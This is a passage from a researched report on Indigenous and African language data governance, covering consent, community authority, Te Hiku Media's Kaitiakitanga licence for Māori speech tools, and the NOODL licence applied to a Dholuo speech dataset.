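| CARE: collective benefit | Speakers get something they can use, such as a dictionary or a transcription tool. |
| CARE: authority to control | The people's own institutions decide on access and can refuse it. |
| CARE: responsibility | Users show how their work helps the speakers, and help them gain the skills to do it themselves. |
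| CARE: ethics | The people's own values determine what counts as harm, including harm from future uses. The catalogue records the purpose and limits of the original consent. |
| OCAP: ownership | The community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. |
| OCAP: control | The community has a say at every stage, from planning the recordings to publishing the results. |
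| OCAP: access | Members can obtain data about themselves wherever it is, and the community decides who else can. |
| OCAP: possession | The community, or a steward it trusts, physically holds the data. |

Possession makes the biggest practical difference. A university could consult a tribe, share its results and still keep the only copy of the recordings on its server. The tribe would then depend on the university's goodwill whenever the two disagreed. If the tribe holds the recordings, it can stop supplying them.

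Equipment for holding data can be cheap. *Hapū data sovereignty* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025), a guide for hapū that are starting out, lists a one-terabyte backup drive at $130 to $300. But the upkeep takes years of work, and most hapū lack the resources of the larger tribal organisations.

Compliance is otherwise largely voluntary. *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) describes an audit of the government's Covid contact-tracing app against 24 criteria from an earlier Māori data governance model. The app met 7, partly met 8 and failed 9. The app was a prominent public project in a country where Māori data sovereignty is relatively well known, so it would be optimistic to expect better compliance from an overseas company.

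### Consent to one thing, used for another

The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, learned how broadly others can interpret signed consent. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood samples from members who hoped for help with diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form described the purpose more broadly, as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

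Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research offended many Havasupai because it contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. The tribe learned of these studies in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether the student had permission to use Havasupai blood.

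The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land and then sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form covered the extra research, though the lead geneticist maintained that it did.

The consent form, read literally, may well have covered research on schizophrenia. But the people who signed it had come because of diabetes, and its vague wording let the researchers treat their signatures as agreement to much more. The phrase "language technology" is at least as vague. A speaker who agrees to it while thinking of a dictionary has literally also agreed to voice cloning and to software that identifies callers by their accent. A clearer form for each donor would have solved only part of the problem, because studies of relatedness and migration made claims about the whole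 tribe, including members who never gave blood.

### Terms that a consent needs

New Zealand's official *Māori data and AI guidance for business* (data.govt.nz) advises setting boundaries for each kind of use and getting explicit permission before training AI on Māori data. Taken strictly, this means asking again for every new project. Twenty requests a month would soon exhaust an archive's elders, but one broad permission would repeat the Havasupai problem. A sensible compromise is for the community to approve some uses in advance, such as dictionaries and school materials, ban others, and have a committee decide on the rest.

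Consent agreements need a separate clause on later models. A developer with permission to train a speech recogniser might fine-tune it into a voice generator, or use its transcripts to train a chatbot, without having to go back to the archive. Consent to "a model" therefore leaves open whether the developer may adapt it, publish its weights or use its output to train another one. Someone has to ask about each of these, since a speaker who has never built software is unlikely to think of them.

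How long should permission last? Much of Ngāti Tiipa's oral history comes from elders who have since died, so nobody can ask them what they think of AI. Permission without an end date also binds grandchildren to uses that nobody today can describe. The Royal Society reports the view that Māori should be able to decide whether their data is open or closed "at any given time". An irrevocable release such as CC0 rules that out. A fixed term would allow it, but few developers will invest in a tool they must scrap after five years. The term could instead apply only to access and new training, so that developers could keep using finished tools.

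A promise to let speakers withdraw their recordings is hard to keep once a model has been trained on them. A steward can delete a recording and tell its licensees to do the same, but the recording's effect remains in the model's weights and is difficult to remove. An honest consent form would explain this before recording begins and specify what withdrawal does achieve, for example that the developer will leave the recording out of the model's next version.

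If one speaker withdraws 2 hours from a collection of 1,000, the next model will be almost unchanged, but if a tribe withdraws 400 hours, the developer may not be able to build a useful one. The right to withdraw protects an individual's privacy and dignity, and it can also give a group bargaining power. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2023 list of rights, which West reproduces, includes rights to consent and to refuse particular uses, along with the possibility of asking for erasure.

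### Which body decides?

Elders, fluent speakers, tribes and state language boards can all plausibly claim to represent a language, and they may give different answers to the same request. Elders often know best what a story means and who may tell it. Fluent speakers do the recording, and a tribe may have lawyers and an elected board. A state language board can speak to ministers, but those ministers may have appointed its members.

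Work on Māori data has mostly treated the tribe (iwi) or the Māori people as a whole as the body in charge. Clark and colleagues argue that this overlooks the hapū, the main social unit that ties people to their land. Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū in the Waikato confederation of 33 iwi and hapū, has run its own data project since 2018. Its members meet at their *marae*, or communal meeting grounds, to discuss which records are precious and who may see them. In May 2024 they decided to revive a council that first met in 1862, to serve as an umbrella authority over the hapū's collective rights.

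Authority can rest with families within a hapū as well as with larger groups. Ngāti Tiipa plans a public website, with oral histories and digitised documents behind a login for descendants whose membership it has confirmed. It is also considering letting only direct descendants view a given line of the family tree. Its researchers now want families to make more of the decisions about family-level records. Different people within one hapū may therefore have the final say over a map, a song and the record of a great-grandmother's marriage.

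The voting rule can matter as much as the level. Suppose a company wants recordings of a dialect that all 33 Waikato groups share, and each group decides independently. If any one group can grant permission and each has only a 10% chance of agreeing, a company that can ask all 33 has a 1 − 0.9³³, or about 97%, chance of getting permission. If all 33 must agree and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance is 0.9³³, or about 3%. In practice, neighbouring groups talk to one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but the first rule would still favour the company and the second the status quo.

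A national body could avoid both extremes, but its mandate would be weaker. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, and some people belong to several, according to *Iwi (tribal) data collection at a primary health care organisation in Aotearoa*. The Iwi Chairs Forum, where tribal leaders discuss national issues, estimates that it represents about two-thirds of Māori, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Iwi Chairs Forum convened*. Even by that estimate, about a third of Māori would be unrepresented.

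Including more groups doesn't always settle who can consent. In Auckland, a 2018 arrangement gave 19 iwi a say in a waterfront development. Te Ao Māori News' *Tamaki Makaurau mana whenua butt heads over consultation process* (2025) quotes Joe Pihema, a board member of Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, who objected that his people never agreed to the arrangement and are the only tribe with authority over that land. Mook Hohneck, the first chair of the forum that brings the groups together, replied that the forum was meant to include tribes and sub-tribes that had been missing out, though he too thought it was no longer working. A dialect or a widely known song has less obvious boundaries than land, so rival claims to it could be harder to settle.

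The most workable approach is probably to let the type of material determine who decides. A family would decide about its genealogy, a hapū about its local stories, and a wider body about a general collection of everyday speech. This resembles the nested institutions that Ostrom found in irrigation systems. Somebody would still have to sort the recordings, and a single hour of conversation may contain all three kinds of material.

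### Speakers outside the structure

Most of these arrangements assume that members live near the people who decide for them. The template *Tuhi Rangi (Council Order) of the Kāhui Rangatira* (2025), written for local Māori councils that want to govern research data, describes the data as an expression of the identity of the *hau kāinga*, the people of the home settlement. A council that adopts this wording still has to decide how much say a descendant living in Sydney has. Ngāti Tiipa wrote its privacy policy with European data protection law in mind, partly because some of its members live overseas.

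Protecting absent members is easier than giving them a vote. Ngāpuhi, a large northern tribe, debated whether members in the cities should have their own seat on the body negotiating its historical claims against the Crown. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Tūhoronuku debates urban representation treaty claims*, many people at city meetings wanted one, but it was opposed by an alliance of hapū, which had fought for recognition of the hapū themselves. Both sides had a point, because people who stay at home do most of the work of keeping a marae going, while those in the cities may most need an app to learn the language.

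Some urban organisations reject tribal authority over their data. During the pandemic, the west Auckland provider Te Whānau o Waipareira and an allied agency sought Ministry of Health records to help them reach unvaccinated Māori. The ministry hesitated, citing privacy and its relationships with iwi. In Waatea News' *NHI “herd number” for Health Ministy* (2022), Waipareira's chief executive, John Tamihere, complained that iwi leaders looked at Māori "a bit like a herd" and that most could not deliver a single service to them. Tamihere had an interest in the outcome, but his argument is serious. A body that can refuse access to data should perhaps have to show that it serves the people the data describes.

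People can also belong to more than one language community. Deaf Māori, for example, have a stake in both New Zealand Sign Language and their tribes' knowledge, so neither a tribal council nor a board of Deaf people could fully represent them on its own. Dalton-Reedy reported that the sign language board wants more Deaf Māori involved in developing new technology.

National borders also complicate consent. Dholuo, the subject of several workshops on data licensing, has speakers in both Kenya and Tanzania, so permission from a Kenyan body would leave out those in Tanzania. Arabic dialects extend over many countries with very different politics. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) recommends advisory boards that balance eastern and western varieties, urban and rural speakers, and older and younger speakers, and that include several countries so that no national variety dominates.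 For dialects without any organised group, researchers would have to identify representative speakers through fieldwork.

Such boards can catch errors and warn of harm, but they do not have a tribe's authority. Ten speakers of a rural dialect chosen by a researcher can give good advice, and the researcher can record their disagreements instead of forcing one answer. But nobody elected the ten, and other speakers cannot remove them. Calling this consultation would be more honest. Where no legitimate body exists, a developer could still get each speaker's consent, publish its plans in the language, leave time for objections and avoid the riskiest uses.

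### Can "community" hide domination?

Even a recognised body may speak mainly for its most powerful members. In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) complain that writers on shared data constantly invoke "community" without examining what it means. They place communities on a scale from thin to thick. In a thin community, people deal with one another through contracts and can easily leave. In a thick one, they share kinship, values and obligations, and may lose much of their identity if they leave. Indigenous data movements are generally near the thick end. A language with millions of speakers in a dozen countries would be much thinner.

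One danger is what Fia and van Maanen call community-washing, in which an organisation attributes trust and solidarity to a group that has little of either. They cite Sidewalk Toronto, a failed plan for a high-tech district, whose designers assumed that the city's many communities shared the same interests. An AI company would be doing something similar if it hired five Māori advisers and announced that "the Māori community" had approved its chatbot.

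The other danger arises within real communities, where policies built around a group's supposed shared values can harm vulnerable minorities whose experience doesn't fit those values. Many Indigenous peoples have traditionally restricted some knowledge by gender or status, and outsiders have no right to abolish such customs. But a council of senior men that controls an archive could refuse to release women's songs to the women who want to teach them. The harm is worse in a thick community because the women cannot simply join another one.

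These women would often have even less influence over a company or a state, but that does not justify the council's power over them.

A stronger reply is that any group of a few thousand people contains dissenters, so a company that treats dissent as proof that nobody can speak for the group will never have to accept a refusal. National parliaments pass binding laws without unanimity. Fia and van Maanen draw on the scholar Taylor Dotson, who denies that people must choose between an oppressive community and complete individual freedom. Institutions can combine community and individual freedom in many ways. The UN Declaration combines them by recognising Indigenous peoples' own institutions but requiring those institutions to respect international human rights standards.

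A community's council has a good case for refusing a developer access to shared recordings, even if some members would have agreed. It has a much weaker case for stopping a member from teaching her own songs or talking to a commercial chatbot in her own language. She should also be able to keep her own voice out of a project the council has approved, see how it reached its decisions and appeal to someone outside it. However, each new right to refuse makes it harder to collect enough speech for a useful tool, and a small language may have few fluent speakers left.

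## How does Te Hiku Media govern Māori speech data and the tools built from it?

Te Hiku Media needed recordings from thousands of people to build a speech recogniser, and it got them while promising contributors that they would still own their voices. The station is a charity in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the Far North, and dates from December 1990, when the government had begun to fund tribal radio. Trustees represent the five iwi that own it: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu.

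### From cassettes to a speech recogniser

The elders met at Mahimaru Marae in May 2013 and passed two resolutions. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, these were to nurture the Māori spoken in the region and to use new technology so that it would survive. According to Lee's article for the chip maker Nvidia, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the elders wanted the station's stories online instead of on cassettes in boxes. Facebook and YouTube would have hosted the archive for free, but their terms give them rights over whatever people upload. Te Hiku therefore built its own platform, which holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century.

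In 2016 Te Hiku Media's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, began interviewing Māori speakers in their nineties and wanted a transcript of each interview. A speech recogniser could produce the transcripts, but training it required many hours of transcribed speech, and very few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe it by ear. According to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), many learners could read Māori aloud, so the staff wrote sentences and asked people to record themselves reading them.

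Elders came to the station to read, but there were too few of them. The staff then offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings, and contacted every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 sentences, totalling 310 hours. The average was about 80 sentences per person, but one teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases.

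Komene said people trusted Te Hiku because it told them, "you still own your audio". The prize and the rivalry must have helped too, but nobody ran the same contest without the promise, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

Asking people to read set sentences also made consent much simpler, because reading someone else's sentence reveals nothing about the reader's family. In the archive interviews, elders talk about their families, and anyone who died before 2016 cannot have agreed to let a machine learn from the recording. Permission can only have come from relatives or from the tribes. The 2013 resolutions are a reasonable basis for it, though elders who voted to use new technology to save the language may not have had machine learning in mind.

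The staff used the 310 hours to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and their first recogniser was 86% accurate. Engineers usually measure errors, with the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words in a correct transcript, *S* the number the machine got wrong, *D* the number it left out and *I* the number it added. A 100-word passage with six wrong words, two missing and two added has a rate of 10%. Te Hiku's staff report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) that they cut the rate from 27% to 10% as they moved to a newer design and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Jones put accuracy at 92% in September 2024. An IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted as *Maori text to speech model spurns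 big techs values* (2026) gave the same figure this May, and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy here means 100% minus the error rate, the recogniser still makes nearly one error for every five words of mixed speech.

### Who can hold back a release

Before Te Hiku releases a model, it checks the error rate and has two or three language specialists read the transcripts. The specialists then meet the three or four engineers. If the specialists think the model is not ready, it goes back for more work, even with a low error rate.

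Leoni and colleagues describe a case where this mattered. The recogniser kept dropping text when a second person started speaking, so the engineers trained a new version that handled the change of speaker better and made fewer errors overall. But it did worse with a pronunciation common among native speakers in the Far North, who often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had transcribed this pronunciation in the standard spelling. The new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

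The specialists would not compromise on this, because the station answers to the people who talk that way. They would have accepted another new fault, in which the model confused the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical in those sentences. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write "h" wherever it heard one. They added about 90 hours of regional Māori from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the "h" fault, and the overall error rate also fell.

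Te Hiku's refusal to ship the faulty version was an unusually strict form of control over a model's behaviour. A company that maximised average accuracy would probably have shipped it, because it made fewer errors overall. Te Hiku could refuse because its own staff trained the model. A licence would not have let them send another firm's model back for retraining.

Staff also decide who works on the data. Jones said that outside data scientists must ask before trying anything, and that the station has let some go because they "just want access to our data". By 2024, nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous.

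### Guardianship and ownership

Te Hiku calls its role *kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship. The root, *tiaki*, means to guard or care for, and the prefix *kai-* marks the person who does it. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* draws on the anthropologist Merata Kawharu, who sees the role as linking ancestors, living people and the things in their care. People hold the role because of that ancestral connection, and it brings duties as well as rights.

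A guardian has to justify each decision by the interests of the people the thing came from, whereas an owner can normally sell it, lock it away or destroy it without explaining why. On this view, it would be wrong to sell the archive to the highest bidder, even if every employee agreed, or to lock it away. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that keeping knowledge from its own people stops them passing it on, and says that data "cannot be kept as a relic in a museum".

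The closest idea to this guardianship in English law is a trust, in which one party holds property for the benefit of another. Beneficiaries can take a trustee to court for breaking the terms of the trust, but Te Hiku's licences set out no procedure for a contributor who thinks the guardian has failed. That contributor is left to complain to Te Hiku's trustees, the five tribes or the public.

Guardianship also conflicts somewhat with the promise that contributors own their audio. Ownership suggests that each of the 2,500 readers could give the same recording to anyone else, while under guardianship the collection is held for a people. The conflict is small in practice, because a developer can do little with seven minutes of one person's reading and only Te Hiku has the whole set.

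A more pointed objection is that Te Hiku has benefited greatly from other people's openness. Its first model came from Mozilla, and it now relies on Nvidia's free software. If everyone guarded their work as closely, a station in Kaitaia could not have started building speech tools. But Te Hiku rejects open licences because most Māori lack the resources to profit from them. That reason doesn't imply that openness is bad, so the station can use Mozilla's code without contradiction. Its approach does work best while others keep sharing.

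### One licence, three tools

Te Hiku publishes versions of its Kaitiakitanga License for different tools. The most important version covers the Papa Reo API, which connects other people's programs to Te Hiku's models. According to Kukutai, users may not use the API for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora (large collections of speech or text), to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. The Spinoff also lists discrimination as a prohibited use. Te Hiku's other tools include Kaituhi, a transcription website, and Rongo, a phone app that scores a learner's pronunciation.

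| | Papa Reo API | Kaituhi | Rongo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the tool | Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku Media |
| Guardian of users' recordings | Whoever submitted them | Whoever uploaded them | Te Hiku Media, for recordings that users choose to share |
| Can Te Hiku use them to improve its models? | Only if their guardian makes them available | Only if their guardian makes them available | Yes, once the user has shared them |
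| Limits on building | No Māori corpora | No Māori datasets or language models | Te Hiku promises to use shared recordings only in ways that fit Māori values and help the language |

Suppose a bank wants callers to be able to speak Māori to its telephone service. If Te Hiku Media accepts this purpose, the bank can sign the agreement and send callers' speech to the API. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains guardian of that speech. The bank breaks the rules if it saves the transcripts and trains its own recogniser on them. Without this ban, an API customer could use Te Hiku's model to label thousands of hours of audio cheaply and then no longer need Te Hiku.

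The same ban is harder to defend when it applies to other Māori. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, a southern tribe that uploads interviews with its own elders remains the guardian of those interviews. But the licence prohibits any attempt to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or models, so, read literally, the tribe could not train a speech recogniser for its own dialect on the transcripts. Te Hiku could give permission, and its declared priorities suggest that it might, but one tribal organisation would then be deciding how another may use interviews with its own elders.

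The Rongo app processes speech on the user's phone, so a learner's mistakes stay there unless she shares them. This protects her privacy, but it also puts a copy of the pronunciation model on every user's phone, where Te Hiku can't monitor it. A model kept on a server is easier to guard, but the learner would have to send recordings of her voice there.

Te Hiku Media gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and people committed to supporting them because its team is too small to answer everyone, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022). In 2018 it was offering its tools to Māori developers free of charge. Outsiders who want the data itself must agree to respect Māori values, stay within the original consent and pass any benefits back to Māori.

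Te Hiku also holds copyright in the licence text, and nobody may reuse it without approval. Pulitzer Center reported in April 2022 that no other organisation had used the data licence, although Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government lab that adopted it, with permission, as the default for Māori cultural content. Te Hiku describes the licence as a living one that will change as Te Hiku sees fit. A guardian needs that freedom because technology changes quickly, but developers who build a business on the API have to accept that the terms may change.

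### Refusing Lionbridge

In 2018 Te Hiku refused to supply Māori speech to Lionbridge, a multinational translation company. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) reported the station's view that Māori should lead in making apps for their own language. Jones later said such companies would sell the language back to the people who had been beaten for speaking it.

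Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes a blog on Māori and technology, praised Te Hiku's work but pointed out that it had a conflict of interest in speaking out against Lionbridge. The two organisations were doing similar work, and a year later the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million to develop Māori language tools. A cheap multinational rival would have weakened the case for that grant. The conflict does not make the refusal wrong. But any community body that builds its own tools will have a commercial reason to turn competitors away, and will often be the only one with enough knowledge to judge them. This is a good reason for someone other than the staff, such as the trustees, to make these decisions.

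Taiuru also retells a story in which the demigod Māui traps a woman's voice in a calabash and will not give it back. He draws the lesson that people can never recover a recorded voice or control who hears it, which applies to recordings on Te Hiku's servers as much as to those on Lionbridge's.

The refusal could protect only the data Te Hiku held. A company could still pay people to record new speech, and at a hypothetical $50 an hour, 310 hours of reading would cost $15,500, a small sum for a multinational. Companies then approached Māori speakers directly, and OpenAI later released Whisper, a speech recogniser that handles some Māori. If the refusal slowed any company down, it was probably because speakers heard about it and turned down the money themselves.

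### The agreement with Radio New Zealand

Te Hiku asked Radio New Zealand, the public broadcaster, for recordings of its old programmes. These include speakers from many tribes, and Te Hiku wanted to train its tools on more dialects. Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the national audiovisual archive, looks after the tapes.

RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) gives the sequence. RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in December 2023 that settled the principles of access. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori, through an online meeting and direct conversations with people and iwi. In September 2024 the three organisations announced four terms:

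1. Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
2. RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
3. Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way the parties have not agreed.
4. A review will check whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, especially names that people no longer use.

The first batch was a selection of audio already available to the public. RNZ had shared its archive with other media before, but never to develop AI tools. In return, it planned to use the Papa Reo API to make its audio easier to search.

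These terms are much more specific than the licence. A programmer in another country could interpret "anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles" in many ways, while a ban on rebroadcasting is easy to understand and check. The fourth term is the most interesting for AI because it makes the tool's quality part of the agreement. The people who supplied recordings of a grandfather's voice have grounds to complain if the tool garbles his name.

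The agreement has gaps, however. Its four terms do not settle whether Te Hiku would be making money from access to the recordings if it later charged a company for transcription by a model that learned partly from RNZ's tapes. Nor do they settle what happens to the model if the parties fall out. The timing of the consultation is also a weakness, because Ngā Taonga consulted iwi before the recordings moved but after the two broadcasters had agreed in principle, when it is harder for anyone to say no. Still, the consultation produced conditions that the parties accepted, and it included people beyond Te Hiku's five owners whose relatives might be on the tapes.

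### Measured against Ostrom's principles

Ostrom's eight principles help to separate what Te Hiku achieves through its licence from what it achieves by other means.

| Principle | What happens at Te Hiku | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Five named iwi own the station, and outside developers must sign before connecting. | Servers, backed by the licence |
| Local rules, fair benefits | Far North speech is a condition of release. Benefits must return to the people the data came from. | Staff for the first, licence for the second |
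| A say in changing the rules | Elders set the direction in 2013 and trustees represent the iwi. Contributors elsewhere have no vote on the licence. | Tribal ownership |
| Monitoring | Te Hiku can log requests that reach its own machines, but not what people do with the results. | Servers |
| Graduated sanctions | Te Hiku can warn a developer or withdraw access. Its licences contain no scale of penalties. | Servers and staff |
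| Cheap conflict resolution | Specialists and engineers settle disputes over releases in a meeting. Outside users have no such forum. | Staff |
| Recognition of the right to organise | The state funds the station and leaves it to set its own terms. | Government |
| Nested institutions | About twenty Māori stations share Te Hiku's Whare Kōrero platform, and each controls its own material. | Servers and trust between stations |

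The licence is Te Hiku's main means of control in only half of one row of the table. Because Te Hiku kept the recordings on its own machines, it could have refused Lionbridge, blocked the faulty model and cut off a customer even if it had written no licence. If it had put the recordings on a public website under the same licence, anyone could have copied them, and Te Hiku would have had to find each offender and then argue about what guardianship means.

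The licence is probably most useful for reassuring speakers. They can read what Te Hiku has promised not to do and hold the station to it. People who trust that promise supply the recordings that give Te Hiku its bargaining power, so the licence can be useful even if an outside developer never reads it.

The third row is the weakest. The 2,500 readers came from across the country, and only some can belong to the five iwi. The readers own their audio, but the trustees who oversee it answer to other people. A national body could give the readers a vote, but it would move decisions away from the Far North speakers whose "h" the specialists defended.

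### Money and position in 2026

Most of Te Hiku's money for servers and staff has come from the state. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* announced the main grant in 2019. *Data Science platform*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), lists the project among four research programmes that share $49 million between 2020 and 2027. Spread over seven years, $13 million is a little under $1.9 million a year. The grant helped pay for a team and one of the fastest AI servers in the country, housed in a building that the chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, calls "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling".

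The grant is almost over, and Te Hiku's other public money is for other purposes. Te Māngai Pāho's *News current affairs reo first tikanga led and Māori based* lists up to $850,000 for regional news. New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026) sets aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting as a whole, covering content, training and adapting to digital media. Some of that could go to speech technology, but Te Hiku would have to compete for it with every other station. If Te Hiku had to lay off its engineers and language specialists, the licence would still be in force, but there would be hardly anyone to apply it.

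Sharing equipment would lower the cost. In June 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the data arm of the tribal leaders' forum, was preparing to open a storage network to Māori organisations, according to Mathieson in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*. A tribe that cannot afford its own machines could use the network to keep its recordings under Māori control, but it would still need people to build anything from them.

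Te Hiku does not appear to have announced a large language model. Its tools transcribe Māori, generate Māori speech and correct learners' pronunciation, but anyone who wants to talk with a chatbot in Māori has to use one from a company that Te Hiku does not govern. Jones and Mahelona expect to have to work with such companies eventually if they want Māori voice assistants on ordinary phones. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who has faced the same choice with Irish, told Pulitzer Center that a good tool on a website is no substitute for one on everybody's phone.

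## How do licences that treat users differently work?

Te Hiku Media decides case by case who may use its Māori data. Lawyers in South Africa and Kenya have tried to put that kind of decision into a standard licence, so that a community does not have to judge each developer from scratch. Their Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) takes its name from the Igbo for building up a community. It lets developers in poorer countries use a dataset on roughly the usual open terms, but requires developers in rich countries to give something back first.

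### The complaint against equal terms

Masakhane, a network of African AI researchers, once relied on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which had Bible translations in many African languages. In *The NOODL license*, Melissa Omino describes how lawyers then read the site's copyright notice and found that it excluded text mining. Omino heads CIPIT, an intellectual property and technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, and is one of NOODL's two main authors. The researchers stopped using the text and started collecting their own data. That is expensive, so they needed grants, and many funders require grantees to release the results under CC0.

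Omino complains that local developers end up collecting data for someone else's business. A company with engineers and a large cluster of chips can turn a CC0 dataset into a product long before a university group in Nairobi can. It can then sell to governments, which are among the biggest customers for language tools, while local developers are still looking for money.

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) tell a story based on their conversations with African data scientists. Four friends and their collaborators label text in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global company builds a translation tool from the text and charges more for it than the schools and start-ups that had supported the project can afford.

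The harm in this story depends on what the company charges for its tool. The friends still have their dataset, so the company's copy doesn't directly deprive them of anything. If the tool were free, local start-ups would lose customers, but speakers would gain a translator. CC0 is therefore more clearly bad for African developers than for African speakers.

Stricter standard licences don't solve the developers' problem either. A Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use would stop the global company, but it would also stop a start-up in Lagos from selling products built with the data. One that forbids adaptations would prevent anyone from publishing an improved version of the data.

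Okorie and Omino base their legal argument on a 2022 case about blind readers in South Africa, who needed a copyright owner's permission to convert a book into a form they could read. The Constitutional Court held that the law could not apply this requirement as if blind and sighted readers were in the same position. Okorie and Omino reason that a data licence likewise should not treat a Kenyan laboratory and an American technology giant as if they had the same computers. The comparison supports easier terms for the laboratory, but it gives less support for extra duties on the company, because the court removed a burden from blind readers without adding one for sighted readers.

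### NOODL clause by clause

The drafters launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. CIPIT's longer summary, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, goes through the terms.

Much as in other open licences, anyone who shares the data must keep the creators' names and copyright notices attached. A speech project can have dozens of speakers, translators and checkers, so the drafters also offer a "split sheet", on which contributors agree at the start who did what and what percentage each contributed.

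The licence is also share-alike, so adapted versions must carry the same licence or a compatible one. If a developer corrects the transcripts and publishes the corrected set, other people get it on NOODL's terms. Users in developing countries are supposed to keep the data within developing countries, though CIPIT also mentions exports elsewhere once the sender has verified the recipient's location.

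*NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains that a developing country, for this purpose, is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. CIPIT's definition of a recipient also requires the person to be both a citizen and a resident of such a country, so a Kenyan student at a British university would apparently not qualify. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to comply with the stricter terms.

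Users in high-income countries must provide a benefit before they use the data. The licence sets no rate, so the dataset's provider decides what to ask for, which could be royalties, access to computers, training or a share in the work of building the product. This requirement, called benefit-sharing, is the main way the licence treats users differently, because nearly all its other terms apply to rich and poor users alike.

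Anyone who breaks the terms loses their rights automatically, but gets them back by correcting the breach within 30 days.

A standard licence is supposed to spare users uncertainty, but accounts of this one differ on what commercial use it permits. Tarkowski, who examined the legal text, found no general restriction on commercial use. Okorie and Omino, who wrote the licence, say that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing countries, and CIPIT describes the same limit. In her February 2025 talk, Omino gave a third version, in which African developers receive the data on CC0 terms.

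### One dataset, two companies

DhoNam is a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language with four to five million speakers. Fifty-nine adults read sentences into their smartphones in October and November 2025, producing 26,091 clips and just over 51 hours of audio. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, at Maseno University in Kenya, is its steward.

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi and a company in California both want to build a telephone service that answers farmers' questions in Dholuo. Kenya is not a high-income country, so the start-up can download the recordings and begin training immediately. The Californian company must first ask Maseno what benefit it wants. Maseno might ask for 2,000 hours of computing time and two paid internships, and the company would have to provide them before it could start training.

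| | Nairobi start-up | Californian company |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the contributors | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a benefit first | No | Yes, as Maseno decides |
| Publish corrected transcripts | Under NOODL or a compatible licence | Under NOODL or a compatible licence |
| Sell the service in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Sell the service in Kenya | Yes on Tarkowski's reading, no on Okorie and Omino's | Yes on Tarkowski's reading, unclear on Okorie and Omino's |

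The last row determines whether the licence helps the start-up at all. Nearly all of its possible customers live in Kenya and Tanzania. If it may sell only in rich countries, its remaining customers are Dholuo speakers who have emigrated, and few of them need advice about maize. Okorie and Omino do not make clear whether the ban on local sales also covers the Californian company. If it does, nobody may sell the service to farmers near Kisumu; otherwise, the Californian company could sell to them while the Kenyan one could not.

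In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, Okorie complains that communities end up paying for products built on datasets they created. A ban on local sales would prevent that, but somebody would still have to pay for the servers. A grant or a government contract might cover them, if a contract doesn't count as a sale. Tarkowski's reading makes much more sense for a licence meant to help African businesses, and Maseno could settle the matter in writing.

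Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), the download page for the recordings, sets out Maseno's own terms. It says that users in developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit Dholuo speakers, for example through scholarships, translation software or support for projects that create jobs. The licence makes a benefit compulsory, but a lawyer in California could read this wording as a request. The page also forbids users to re-share the dataset or clone its speakers' voices, so neither company could make the telephone service speak in a contributor's voice, whatever it paid.

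### How Dholuo contributors chose the licence

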